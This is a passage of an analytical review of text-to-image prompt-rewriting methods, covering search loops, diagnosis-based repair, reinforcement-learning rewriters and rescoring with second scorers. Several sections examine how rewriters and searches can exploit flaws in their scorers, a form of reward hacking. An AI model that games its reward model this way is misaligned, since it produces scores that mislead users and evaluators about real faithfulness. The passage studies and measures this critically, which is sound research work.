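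But those images came from 2,000 different captions. Recall could rise even if each rewrite made the images for its own caption less varied, as long as different rewrites added different settings. For example, the bike from one caption might always be on a forest path and the bike from another always on a beach. The woman who wants to choose among ten varied bikes would need a measure of the variety within her own ten images.

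### Inferring what the scorer rewards

Mañas and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of their scorers. Kim and colleagues wanted a loop that works without a description of the scorer, for example when the scorer predicts a particular user's taste. When they removed the description from a loop modelled on OPRO, the search needed roughly twice as many rewrites to reach the same score. Their method, RATTPO (Reward-Adaptive Test-Time Prompt Optimization), asks the language model to infer a description of the scorer from the scores.

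In the first round, the language model writes eight paraphrases of the prompt without seeing any scores, and the program scores each on ten images. In every later round, the language model receives up to 16 of the best rewrites so far and 16 of the worst, and writes four hypotheses about what raises the score. It then gets four separate requests, each containing one hypothesis and the eight best rewrites, and answers each with two new rewrites. After 20 rounds, the program has scored 160 rewrites, using 1,600 images in total, and returns the one with the highest score.

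One example starts with a prompt describing a vintage camera between two glass teacups in a greenhouse. With DSG as the scorer, one of the language model's hypotheses was that the prompt should specify exactly where the camera stands and from which angle the viewer sees it. With a scorer that predicts general human preference, one hypothesis concerned lighting and depth of focus. The language model received only numbers from both scorers, so apart from chance variation in what it writes, the difference must have come from which rewrites scored well.

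RATTPO's language model, unlike OPT2I's, receives no scores for individual questions, so it can't target a particular failed question. Instead, each hypothesis must name an aspect that is "left unspecified in the original prompt or could be further refined", and the rewrites must fill it in with concrete details. RATTPO therefore systematically looks for additions, which OPT2I discourages. Both loops tell the language model to preserve the original meaning, but a rewrite can do that and still add details the user didn't ask for, such as brown leather on a "vintage camera".

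Kim and colleagues compared RATTPO with three general-purpose search methods that they adapted to images:

- OPRO uses only the list of scored attempts and leaves the language model to notice any pattern.
- EvoPrompt keeps a population of eight rewrites. The language model combines parts of several into a new one, which replaces its parent if it scores higher.
- GEPA has the language model reflect on how a prompt performed and then revise it. In this comparison its only feedback was the score, although methods of this kind usually draw on richer information, such as a record of what went wrong.

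### Results on held-out seeds

For the test with DSG, Kim and colleagues took the 185 PartiPrompts that Mañas and colleagues had used and kept the 64 on which the generator SDXL-Turbo scored lowest. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the rewrites for every search method. After each search, Kim and colleagues scored the winning rewrite on ten held-out seeds to check whether it had won by luck, a check that the OPT2I results lacked.

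| Method | After 80 rewrites | After 160 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| GEPA | 0.581 | 0.590 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Best paraphrase | 0.621 | 0.617 |
| OPRO | 0.615 | 0.619 |
| OPT2I | 0.627 | 0.643 |
| OPRO with a description of DSG | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| RATTPO | 0.639 | 0.650 |

On new seeds, the best of 160 blind paraphrases raised the score by 0.142, compared with 0.175 for RATTPO and 0.168 for OPT2I. Paraphrasing alone therefore achieved 81 per cent of RATTPO's gain and 85 per cent of OPT2I's. For a prompt with eight DSG questions, the gain from paraphrasing is a little more than one extra "yes" per image. RATTPO's additional 0.033 is about one more "yes" in every four images.

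GEPA and EvoPrompt did slightly worse than paraphrasing, and OPRO did about the same, so a list of scores doesn't by itself improve a search. The methods that clearly did better either gave the language model a description of what the scorer measures or had it write down its own guess at this.

The differences among the top methods are too small to rank them. Kim and colleagues give no error margins for this comparison. If the difference between two methods varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 64 prompts would have a standard error of 0.0125. The 0.007 difference between RATTPO and OPT2I could then easily be due to chance, while the 0.033 difference between RATTPO and paraphrasing would be 2.6 standard errors.

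The paraphrase score fell slightly, from 0.621 at 80 rewrites to 0.617 at 160. The best score can't fall on the seeds used for the search, because the 160 rewrites include the first 80, but it can fall on new seeds if the later winner scored higher in the search by luck. The drop is too small to mean anything in itself, but the second 80 paraphrases brought no detectable benefit. Repetition is another likely reason, since the language model received the same request in every round with no record of its earlier answers and may have run out of new wordings. OPT2I gained 0.016 over the same range.

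These results may not fully extend to typical requests, because the 64 hardest of 185 prompts leave more room for improvement. The baseline may also be biased. Kim and colleagues picked the prompts by their average score over ten images, and some of those averages will have been low by chance. If the same images supplied the reported baseline of 0.475, that figure is too low and every method's gain is too large by the same amount. The comparison between methods would be unaffected.

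Kim and colleagues repeated the DSG experiment with two other language models and found a similar pattern. With Llama 4 Maverick, RATTPO gained 0.179 and paraphrasing 0.147; with Mistral Small 4, the gains were 0.163 and 0.138. Changing the generator from SDXL-Turbo to FLUX.1-schnell made a bigger difference. RATTPO's gain fell from 0.174 to 0.131 and paraphrasing's from 0.142 to 0.079, so paraphrasing now achieved only 60 per cent of RATTPO's gain. The smaller gains may partly reflect the choice of prompts, since the hardest prompts for SDXL-Turbo are not necessarily the hardest for another generator.

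RATTPO worked better with several hypotheses per round than with one or two. It scored 0.619 with none, 0.622 with one or two, 0.650 with four and 0.645 with eight. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of any single guess, which can send a whole round in the wrong direction. The score dropped to 0.639 when the language model formed its hypotheses from only the best rewrites, rather than from the best and the worst. Given the likely margin of error, these differences support the design only weakly, although four hypotheses and the mix of best and worst rewrites also did better in a separate test with the human-preference scorer.

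### Loops that diagnose the image first

OPT2I and RATTPO need hundreds of images because they learn mainly by trying rewrites. Other methods have a vision model describe what is wrong with an image, then edit the prompt to correct it. *TextMatch: Enhancing Image-Text Consistency Through Multimodal Optimization* (2024) is an early work with the same aim.

*VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to a single correction. The generator makes one image from the original prompt, and a vision model answers the DSG questions about it. A language model then expands each element that received a "no", adding attributes, actions or spatial relations, and combines the expanded elements with the rest into a new prompt. If the image shows the bike standing upright, the language model adds detail about how the bike lies but doesn't expand the description of the snow. A last step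 adds keywords that should make the image more attractive.

On the DSG test set, VisualPrompter raised the average score from 67.5 to 69.5 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 72.1 to 77.0 with version 2.1, from 79.1 to 84.3 with Flux-dev and from 79.5 to 82.6 with Janus-Pro. The method generates one rewrite and uses it regardless of its score, so these gains don't come from picking the highest-scoring of many rewrites. But Qwen2-VL, the vision model used to identify errors in the original images, was also used to score the results. If it tends to miss small objects, a rewrite that makes them larger will raise the score even when the first image was already correct.

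*One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that different faults need different changes to the prompt's wording. Its method, TARA, sorts the failed questions into eight types and has a repair rule for each. For example, it corrects a wrong count by adding an explicit number and an instruction to keep the objects apart, a wrong relation by specifying a definite layout, and missing text by putting the exact words in quotation marks. A language model drafts several versions and merges them into one prompt, which the generator uses to make a second image. TARA keeps the second image only if it scores higher than the first.

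Across the same four generators, TARA averaged 76.4 on DSG prompts, compared with 70.8 for VisualPrompter and about 68.3 for the original prompts. VisualPrompter gained about 2.5 points in this run, less than the average of 3.8 that Wu and colleagues obtained. TARA took 16 seconds per prompt and OPT2I took 28 minutes, but TARA ran on different hardware and used far fewer images.

Not all of TARA's improvement can be credited to its wording, because TARA returns one of two images, whereas OPT2I returns a prompt that should work on any seed. In the earlier example, the bike prompt yields a perfect image 70 per cent of the time and averages 0.90. If a loop draws a second image whenever the first has a fault and keeps the better of the two, the average rises to 0.97, even if the prompt stays the same. The user still gets a better image, but if she generated ten more with the rewritten prompt,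 she might find no improvement.

The experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest that both parts matter. The average fell by 3.6 points when they always kept the second image, and by 3.8 when they removed the explicit fault types but kept the choice between images. TARA adopted only 22.5 to 29.7 per cent of the repairs, depending on the type of fault. So even with a diagnosis and a specialized rule, one rewrite usually doesn't produce a higher-scoring image, which is consistent with the weak average rewrites in OPT2I.

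*GenPilot* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a written diagnosis of the image's faults with a long search. It looks for faults in two ways. A vision-language model answers questions drawn from the prompt, and it also writes a full description of the image, which a second step compares with the prompt. In principle, this comparison can reveal faults that the questions can't. If the picture of the bike also contained a dog that wasn't in the prompt, no DSG question would cover it, but a full description would probably include it.

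GenPilot then traces each fault to the sentence in the prompt that caused it and rewrites that sentence in several ways. In the main experiments, it produces 20 candidate prompts per cycle for ten cycles. It scores the candidates, sorts them into five groups of similar prompts, and draws further candidates from the most promising group. Its record of earlier attempts includes both scores and written explanations of the faults.

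Ye and colleagues tested GenPilot on 264 difficult prompts from DPG-bench, a collection of long, detailed descriptions, because people mostly revise a prompt when the first image disappoints them. With FLUX.1-schnell, the score rose from 68.16 to 73.32. A baseline that kept the prompt fixed and used the extra computation to generate more samples reached 70.26, so more than half of the improvement depended on the wording. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score rose by about nine points, from 53.16 to 62.12. The 16.9 per cent improvement given in the abstract is relative to the starting score.

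On the shorter prompts of GenEval, another benchmark, GenPilot raised FLUX.1-schnell's score from 65.82 to 69.60. Most of the gain came from prompts about position, where the score rose from 29.00 to 41.50. On single-object prompts, which the generator already handled almost perfectly, rewriting lowered the score from 99.69 to 97.19. Without its record of earlier attempts, GenPilot scored only 66.05 overall, below the 66.59 of a simpler prompt-engineering baseline. This matches OPT2I's result that feedback helps mainly when it accumulates over several rounds.

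GenPilot's search used ratings from a vision-language model, while its reported results are the benchmarks' own scores. This is an advantage over OPT2I's results, because a rewrite that merely exploited the rating model would not automatically have scored well. But none of these three diagnosing loops was compared with the best of an equal number of blind paraphrases, so it is hard to say how much the diagnosis contributes.

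### Do better generators gain less?

A search has less to correct when the generator already follows its prompts, and the GenPilot results fit this expectation. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weakest of six generators, gained 8.96 points, while the two strongest, DALL-E 3 and Sana, gained 2.04 and 1.40. Kim and colleagues also saw smaller gains with FLUX.1-schnell than with SDXL-Turbo.

Other results don't fit this pattern. TARA gained 7.3 to 8.9 points with each of its four generators, and it gained the most with Janus-Pro, one of the two strongest. VisualPrompter gained more with Flux-dev than with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wu and colleagues point out that stronger generators handle long sentences and fine details better, which would let them make more use of an elaborate rewrite. A better generator may have fewer faults to correct but respond more reliably to a correction. Which effect is stronger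 probably depends on the prompts.

The recent experiments don't establish how well prompt search works with the generators of 2026. RATTPO pairs language models from 2026 with two older, fast generators that make an image in one or four steps. Liu and colleagues also measured results on older generators, and they give only selected examples from the commercial systems Doubao and GPT Image. Other work from 2026, including *PRISM* and *SCOPE*, trains a rewriter instead of running a new search for every prompt.

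### The four assumptions after the search

These experiments are most relevant to the third of the four assumptions behind a higher score, that the rewrite with the best measured score is truly among the best. The winners of the paraphrase baseline, OPT2I and RATTPO all beat the original prompt by at least 0.14 on held-out seeds, so luck with the search seeds can't explain the gains. The result also supports OPT2I's method, whose original gains included an unknown amount of luck. But beating the original prompt doesn't show that a winner is among the best of the 160 rewrites. Testing that would require scoring the runners-up on new seeds too.

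Generating images from new seeds can't test the second assumption, that the scorer tracks faithfulness on the images the search reaches, because the scorer repeats its mistakes on the new images. Kim and colleagues found that RATTPO's gain persisted under a different vision model, which is a separate kind of evidence.

The DSG experiments cannot test the first assumption, that the prompt states the important parts of the user's intent. The prompts came from benchmark collections, and nobody in the experiments had a particular image in mind.

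Kim and colleagues came closer to a particular user's wishes by using ViPer as the scorer. ViPer predicts how much a person will like an image from examples of images that person preferred and rejected. They optimized ten prompts for each of ten users. RATTPO raised the intended user's predicted preference by 0.197 and that of the other nine by an average of 0.021. A search can therefore adapt to an individual when the scorer has information about her beyond the prompt. But these preferences are still a model's predictions, and one can't infer from a user's general liking for warm colours that she wants a child's red bike today.

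DSG doesn't score additions, so it can't test the fourth assumption, that they are harmless. But one comparison suggests that a high score doesn't require many of them. When Kim and colleagues described DSG to the language model in OPRO, they wrote that extra detail is "useful only when it helps make those facts visually recognizable". With that instruction, OPRO scored 0.649, practically the same as the 0.650 of RATTPO, which deliberately fills in what the user left open. If the language model followed the instruction, a search could get nearly all of the gain without specifying the colour of the bike.

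## Training experiments: rewriters taught by a score

A search loop such as OPT2I starts over with every prompt. If one user's search reveals, after 400 images, that the generator draws a fallen bike more reliably when "lying on its side" comes first, the next user's search starts without that information. Training a rewriter stores such findings in the language model's weights. Over thousands of prompts, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that rewrites like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the result a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible rewrite of a given prompt. The same policy then serves every user and needs only one pass through the language model per prompt.

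Training a rewriter can take surprisingly few images. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 prompts, with four rewrites per prompt and three passes through the set. That comes to 12,000 images, as many as 20 full-budget OPT2I searches. In use, the rewriter added about 10 seconds to the 20 seconds the generator needed for an image.

Training also changes which errors matter. In a search, a lucky batch of four images can decide which rewrite the user gets. In training, a lucky or unlucky image moves the weights only slightly, and over thousands of prompts most of these movements cancel. The scorer's mistakes don't cancel, because they move the weights in the same direction every time. If the vision model tends to overlook small objects, the policy may learn to describe everything in close-up, even when the user wants a small bike on a wide pavement.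 A fixed habit like this is easier to detect than a search that exploits the scorer differently for each prompt, because anyone can run a few thousand prompts through the policy and look for recurring patterns.

### Promptist and the aesthetic reward

Promptist (2022) began with GPT-2, a small language model, and 90,000 hand-engineered prompts from the gallery website Lexica. Its developers made four plainer versions of each prompt, for example by cutting off the style phrases or having a larger language model rephrase the text. They then trained GPT-2 to turn the plain versions back into the engineered ones. This supervised stage used no images or scores.

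Reinforcement learning followed. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* defines a reward with three terms. With $I_p$ for an image made from the rewrite $p$ and $I_{p_0}$ for one made from the original prompt,

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[g(I_p) - g(I_{p_0})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\min(20\cos(p_0, I_p) - 5.6,\; 0)\big] - 0.2\,\log\frac{\pi(p \mid p_0)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(p \mid p_0)}.$$

The function $g$ predicts how attractive people would find an image, so the first term is the predicted gain in attractiveness. The middle term penalizes low relevance, measured by the CLIP cosine between the image and the original prompt. It is zero when the cosine is at least 0.28, and each 0.01 drop below that subtracts 0.2 points. The last term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for making a rewrite much more probable than it was under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model at the end of the supervised stage.

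Under the relevance guard, a 0.2-point gain in attractiveness therefore offsets a drop in the cosine from 0.28 to 0.27, while raising the cosine above 0.28 does not increase the score. On prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users, the average scores were as follows.

| Prompt | Attractiveness | CLIP cosine with original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Hand-engineered | 5.87 | 0.26 |
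| Rewrite after the supervised stage | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Promptist raised the images' attractiveness score by 0.79 points but lowered their cosine similarity to the users' original prompts by 0.02. The lower similarity reduced the reward by about 0.4, less than the gain from attractiveness, so the reward still rose overall.

Mañas and colleagues confirmed the loss with a different measure. They ran Promptist on MSCOCO captions and scored four images per prompt with DSG. The score fell by 3.56 points with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator Promptist had trained with, and by 3.29 with LDM-2.1. OPT2I raised the score by 14.16 and 11.21 on the same generators, but the comparison is biased in its favor because it selected each winning prompt by DSG score. Promptist's loss is the more trustworthy figure, because Promptist was not trained on DSG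 and selection error can't have caused the drop.

Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the emphasis on aesthetics, which is a plausible explanation. Promptist keeps the sentence "The roof is wet from the rain" and adds "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting", "artstation" and several similar phrases. These phrases affect the generated image but don't describe a roof or rain. An attractive image of a dry roof could therefore gain on aesthetics and lose very little on CLIP, which is better at detecting objects than at detecting their condition.

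But the reward can't be the whole explanation. In the table, the cosine had already dropped to 0.25 after the supervised stage, before the model received any reward, and most of the gain in attractiveness had appeared by then too. Reinforcement learning then recovered a little relevance. GPT-2 seems to have learned to pile on style words from the human prompts it imitated. The two losses may not have exactly the same cause, though, because these figures are CLIP scores on gallery prompts, while Mañas and colleagues measured DSG on captions.

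### When every prompt gets the same ending

Training a policy to maximize a reward does not encourage it to keep producing varied rewrites once it has found one that works. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* tests how far this went in Promptist with a baseline that uses no language model and attaches the endings Promptist adds most often to the user's prompt. On MSCOCO captions, the fixed endings earned a reward of 0.75 against Promptist's 0.65, and on very short prompts written by ChatGPT they earned 0.82 against 0.76. Promptist did better on the two sets of gallery prompts, by 0.04 and 0.07. These results suggest that much of what Promptist learned from more than a million training prompts was a handful of phrases.

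The proposed remedy, Prompt Adaptation with GFlowNets (PAG), trains the policy to sample good rewrites instead of settling on the best. Its target is

$$\pi^*(p \mid p_0) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(p \mid p_0)\,\exp\!\big(r(p_0, p)/\beta\big),$$

with $\beta = 0.05$ and a reward $r$ that combines attractiveness and relevance as Promptist's does. Suppose two rewrites were equally likely after the supervised stage and one earns 0.05 more reward. It should then appear 2.7 times as often as the other, and both stay in use. If the difference is 0.5, the ratio is about 22,000 and the weaker rewrite effectively disappears.

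In theory, Promptist's objective leads to a distribution of the same form, with 0.2 in place of 0.05, which would make its rewrites even more varied. Its collapse therefore probably came from the training process rather than the objective. PAG's history supports this, because a plain version of the method also drifted towards near-identical rewrites while a growing share of the network's neurons stopped responding. The full version periodically resets one layer of an auxiliary network, replays earlier high-reward rewrites and gives credit at each word instead of only at the end. Removing the replay lowered the reward on MSCOCO captions from 0.88 to 0.30, while removing the word-by-word credit lowered it to 0.56 and halved the variety of the rewrites.

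PAG's rewrites of MSCOCO captions are far more varied than Promptist's, with an average distance between them of 0.32 compared with 0.07. The resulting images are only slightly more varied, at 0.21 compared with 0.19 on a similar measure. Varied wording does little for a user who wants ten different bikes to choose from if the pictures look alike. That user would want to know whether rewriting produces more varied images than the original prompt, but the experiment has no figure for images from the unchanged prompt.

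PAG's reported advantage in reward is also inflated, because the figure for every method is the reward of the best of 16 rewrites, averaged over prompts. Picking the best of 16 brings back selection error and favours a policy whose rewrites vary more in quality, since a wider spread has a higher maximum even when the average is the same. A service that sends one rewrite to the generator would see a smaller advantage, or possibly none.

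### Group-relative policy optimization

Promptist's training algorithm needed an extra network to predict the reward each prompt would normally bring. Several newer rewriters use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead compares rewrites of the same prompt with each other.

Take the bike prompt again. The policy writes a group of four rewrites, the generator makes one image from each, and the scorer gives the images 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

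$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Here the average is 2/3 and the standard deviation 0.236, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. An update of the weights then makes the first rewrite more probable and the last one less so, by maximizing

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

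averaged over prompts. $G$ is the size of the group and $\rho_i$ is the rewrite's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value in RePrompt, a good rewrite earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as probable, which keeps a single group from moving the policy too far. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one at the end of the supervised stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

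Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small score differences, which matters for scorer exploitation. If the four images had scored 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the advantages would be the same as before. On a prompt that the generator already handles well, a slight scorer bias, say toward warm light, carries as much weight as the difference between a fallen bike and an upright one. DSG would give four perfect images the same score, so the policy would learn nothing from them. A reward model with a continuous output will nearly always rank them, so easy prompts may mainly train the policy to match the scorer's biases.

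### PromptEnhancer

The largest published training effort of this kind in 2025 came from Tencent's Hunyuan group. In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters to reason in writing about a prompt before rewriting it. They kept the image generator, HunyuanImage 2.1, frozen.

The supervised stage used the 485,119 examples left after automatic filtering and selection by human annotators. Each contains a short prompt, a chain of reasoning and a long rewrite, the last two written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A captioning model produced the short prompts from existing images, so they don't express any user's intent. Gemini was instructed to respect the subject and its stated attributes, and to assume a photographic style if the prompt named none. The rewriter can learn this default from the training data and apply it for all its users.

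GRPO then trained the policy on about 50,000 further prompts, with eight rewrites and eight images per prompt. One pass through the set takes 400,000 images, about as many as 1,000 average OPT2I searches on PartiPrompts. The paper's table of settings lists one pass but its text gives ten, so it is unclear how long the policy was trained.

The scores came from AlignEvaluator, a reward model that Wang and colleagues built for the purpose. It covers 24 kinds of error in six groups, including misread negation ("no scallions"), wrong counts and misplaced lettering. This should make it a better guide than CLIP, which reduces the whole comparison to the angle between a text embedding and an image embedding. But according to the paper, Wang and colleagues trained AlignEvaluator on images paired with rewritten prompts, while in GRPO it scores each image against the user's original prompt.

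Because of that mismatch, the evaluator may be scoring a kind of text it was never trained on, since rewrites are long and explicit and user prompts are short. Its errors on such text are unknown. It is also hard to predict how it will score additions. In a training pair, a forest in the image would normally have a forest in the text to match it. If the evaluator has learned that everything in an image should appear in the text, it will lower the score for a forest when the user asked only for a bike, which would unintentionally discourage unrequested additions. If it has instead learned that rich, detailed images tend to deserve high scores, it will reward the forest whatever the user typed. Human labels for the same images against both the user prompt and the rewrite would show which happens, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

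On their benchmark of 6,687 prompts, accuracy rose by 5.1 points on average. It improved in 20 of the 24 categories:

| Category | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Similarity ("a lake shaped like a guitar") | +17.3 |
| Counterfactual scenes | +17.2 |
| Counting | +15.0 |
| Resolving pronouns | +13.9 |
| Facial expression | +12.0 |
| Attributes bound to the right entity | +11.3 |
| Artistic style | +0.9 |
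| Size; interaction with contact | 0.0 |
| Text layout | −0.7 |
| Interaction without contact | −0.9 |

Nine categories outside this table also gained more than 5 points, so a plain average over all 24 would be at least 5.4. The reported figure is 5.1, presumably because common categories are weighted more heavily, and artistic style, one of the most common, barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes over-specifies a simple request, which might explain the two declines. Both declines are less than a point, so they could also be due to chance, given that an average category covers about 1,100 prompts (at about four categories per prompt).

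The bigger uncertainty is whether people or AlignEvaluator produced these accuracy figures. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as "based on human evaluation" but don't state which. If people judged the images, the gains are good evidence that the images are more faithful. If AlignEvaluator did, the gains show only that the policy learned to raise its own reward model's scores on new prompts, which rules out luck but not exploiting flaws in the scorer. The results also compare the finished rewriter only with unrewritten prompts, so they can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of training on half a million examples written by Gemini.

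The English test prompts average around 500 characters. A user who writes that much has probably stated most of what they want, so a gain on these prompts is weak evidence that rewriting would help with a short one, such as nine words about a bike.

### RePrompt

RePrompt shows more clearly what each training stage contributes. Its rewriter is Qwen2.5-3B, which is less than half the size of PromptEnhancer's and also reasons before rewriting. The image part of the reward gives equal weight to ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, and to a rating of consistency and quality by the vision-language model GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues tested the trained rewriter on GenEval, whose scoring was not used in the reward. The scores with the generator FLUX.1 were as follows.

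| Prompts | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Both stages (RePrompt) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

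Rewriting prompts with an untrained language model or with GPT-4 made the images less accurate in the number of objects they showed. RePrompt reports a 22 per cent improvement in counting, but this is relative to the untrained rewriter. The gain over the user's own prompt is 0.02, so training mostly made up for the accuracy lost by rewriting. The position score rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.62. For "a photo of a dog above a cow", the rewrite specifies a high-angle shot, which gives the generator a plausible way to draw something it would otherwise get wrong.

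A separate scorer confirmed the gains, so exploitation of GPT-4V or ImageReward can't easily explain them. Scores also rose with two generators not used in training, from 0.69 to 0.75 with Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.54 to 0.62 with PixArt-Σ. The result is limited by the training prompts, which Wu and colleagues built from six templates adapted from GenEval's, with different objects. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the spatial score with FLUX.1 still rose from 0.249 to 0.330, but the score for complex prompts rose only from 0.362 to 0.372 and the texture score didn't improve.

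Reinforcement learning scored 0.72 overall with the written reasoning and 0.68 without it, which was no better than the untrained model. Mixing the two image rewards, ImageReward and GPT-4V, also helped a little. Training with ImageReward alone reached 0.70 and with GPT-4V alone 0.69, and both runs were less stable than the mixed run. This is consistent with the two scorers making different mistakes.

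### What the guards guard against

All these systems include something meant to keep the rewriter from straying, and the guards are weaker than they look.

The most common penalty is for moving away from the reference model. Promptist gives it a weight of 0.2, RePrompt 0.04 and PromptEnhancer 0.001, but these weights are hard to compare because the systems scale their rewards differently. The penalty limits over-optimization, which is Promptist's stated reason for using it. But it depends only on how far the rewriter moves from the supervised model's behavior, regardless of how far the rewrite moves from the user's prompt. If supervised training has taught the model to put every bike in a forest, the penalty discourages it from unlearning this.

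Limits on length come closer to restricting additions. Promptist's developers noticed that long rewrites sometimes gave attractive but misleading images, especially for short prompts, so they capped each training rewrite at a random length between 15 and 75 tokens (words or pieces of words). RePrompt rewards rewrites of 15 to 77 tokens and penalizes all others. The upper limit is needed because generators accept only so much text. The lower limit pushes the policy to lengthen short prompts. "A photo of a couch below a vase" has only eight words, so a policy that left it unchanged would lose reward even if the images were already perfect.

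Relevance terms are the only safeguards that compare the image with the user's words. Like the consistency scores in a search loop, they can detect contradictions but miss most unrequested additions. PromptEnhancer may be an exception, because its AlignEvaluator might penalize additions by accident.

Hardly anyone has tested what the guards achieve. The ablations of RePrompt vary the training stages, the reasoning and the image rewards, but never remove the length limits or the KL penalty. PAG comes closest, with runs at four values of $\beta$, which sets the pull towards the supervised model. The three higher values performed about equally well, but at the lowest, 0.01, the rewrites collapsed into a few patterns and the reward fell. This shows that training needs some pull to stay stable. The runs measured only reward and variety, so they did not test whether the pull keeps rewrites faithful.

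### Rewriters of 2026 and joint training

More recently, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *APE*, trained smaller rewriters, such as Qwen3-4B, with rewards computed from the finished images, again keeping the generator frozen. One version rewrites the prompt in a single pass. The other uses a router to pick which aspects of the prompt need work, separate rewriters for those aspects, and a composer to combine the results. When there are several rewards, the training normalizes each one separately, which should stop the reward with the widest spread from dominating.

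They report that training narrowed the gap to large commercial rewriters from 9 per cent to a range between 3 per cent behind and 2 per cent ahead. The examples suggest how training helped. In one, "A photo of four donuts" becomes four donuts with four different flavours in a line on a kitchen counter. Describing each donut separately plausibly helps the generator produce the right number, but the result is worse for someone who wanted four identical donuts. For image editing, the router can also leave a simple instruction unchanged, which RePrompt's length reward penalises.

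Other researchers have begun to train the language side and the image side together. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a shift towards optimizing several modules at once. One of its examples is Think-Then-Generate, where the language model that encodes the prompt first rewrites it by reasoning about positions, quantities and attributes. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) mentions UniGRPO, which applies GRPO jointly to the reasoning text and the image generation.

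Training the rewriter and generator together could improve faithfulness, since the generator can learn to follow the details that the rewriter supplies. But because joint training changes the generator, it makes distortions possible again, such as the duplicated limbs that Hong and colleagues found. The two models could also settle on wordings that affect the image in ways a reader of the rewritten prompt would not predict.

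## Rescoring experiments: second scorers and human raters

A rewriter that has learned to exploit its scorer will keep getting high scores from that scorer, even on new prompts and new seeds. Researchers need a different scorer or human raters to learn whether the images are more faithful.

### The same images under a second vision model

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind on their search method, RATTPO. During the search, GPT-6 Luna wrote and answered the DSG questions. Kim and colleagues then had another vision model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer the same questions about images generated on held-out seeds from the original prompts and the winning rewrites.

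| Vision model | Original prompt | Winning rewrite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, used in the search | 0.475 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, held out | 0.504 | 0.635 | 0.131 |

When the held-out model scored the images, the gain was 0.131, about three quarters of the original 0.175. The missing quarter could be scorer exploitation, meaning the search found rewrites whose images Luna overrates. Two other things would also shrink the gain, but Kim and colleagues don't discuss them.

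Kim and colleagues kept the 64 of 185 prompts that had the lowest starting scores. Some of those prompts scored low because the images were bad, and others probably because Luna wrongly answered "no", for instance by overlooking a small object. A model that doesn't make the same mistakes would score the same images higher, which fits Gemini's starting value of 0.504. In that case, selecting these prompts lowered the baseline on Luna, the optimized scorer, and inflated its gain. If 0.504 were the right baseline for both models, Luna's gain would be 0.146 and Gemini's would be 90 per cent as large. This calculation assumes that the two models are equally strict on average, which Kim and colleagues could check by having both score images for the 121 prompts they left out.

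The other possible explanation is ordinary inaccuracy. Suppose Luna were always right and Gemini got one question in eight wrong at random. A real gain of 0.175 would then shrink to 0.131, because random errors pull low scores up and high scores down. Both differences in the table go in that direction, so the figures are compatible with no exploitation.

These results also leave open that exploitation could account for more than a quarter of the gain, because both models answered the same questions. If Luna derived a faulty question from the prompt, like the one that asked whether the horse was on the hay, both models would give the same wrong image a high score. A stricter test would have an unrelated language model write new questions from the original prompt.

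Kim and colleagues applied the check only to RATTPO. On the optimized scorer, RATTPO beat the best blind paraphrase by 0.033, which is less than the 0.044 it lost when the vision model changed. The paraphrase winners would probably lose something too, since Luna also selected them, so RATTPO may still be ahead under Gemini, but we can't tell from the published figures. There is now fairly good evidence that rewriting helps, but the evidence that a clever search beats a simple one still comes from a single scorer.

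### Preference scores and image statistics

A second vision model answering the same questions measures nearly the same thing as the first. Kim and colleagues also tried scores that measure something else. They optimized prompts for DSG with OPT2I, the search loop designed for that score, and scored the resulting images with the preference model ImageReward. The average ImageReward score rose only from 0.813 to 0.827, while the best of 160 blind paraphrases chosen for ImageReward itself reached 1.062. The OPT2I prompts rose from 86.0 to 86.6 on LLMGrader, a language model's overall mark out of 100, and fell from 0.497 to 0.478 on ViPer, which predicts an individual's taste.

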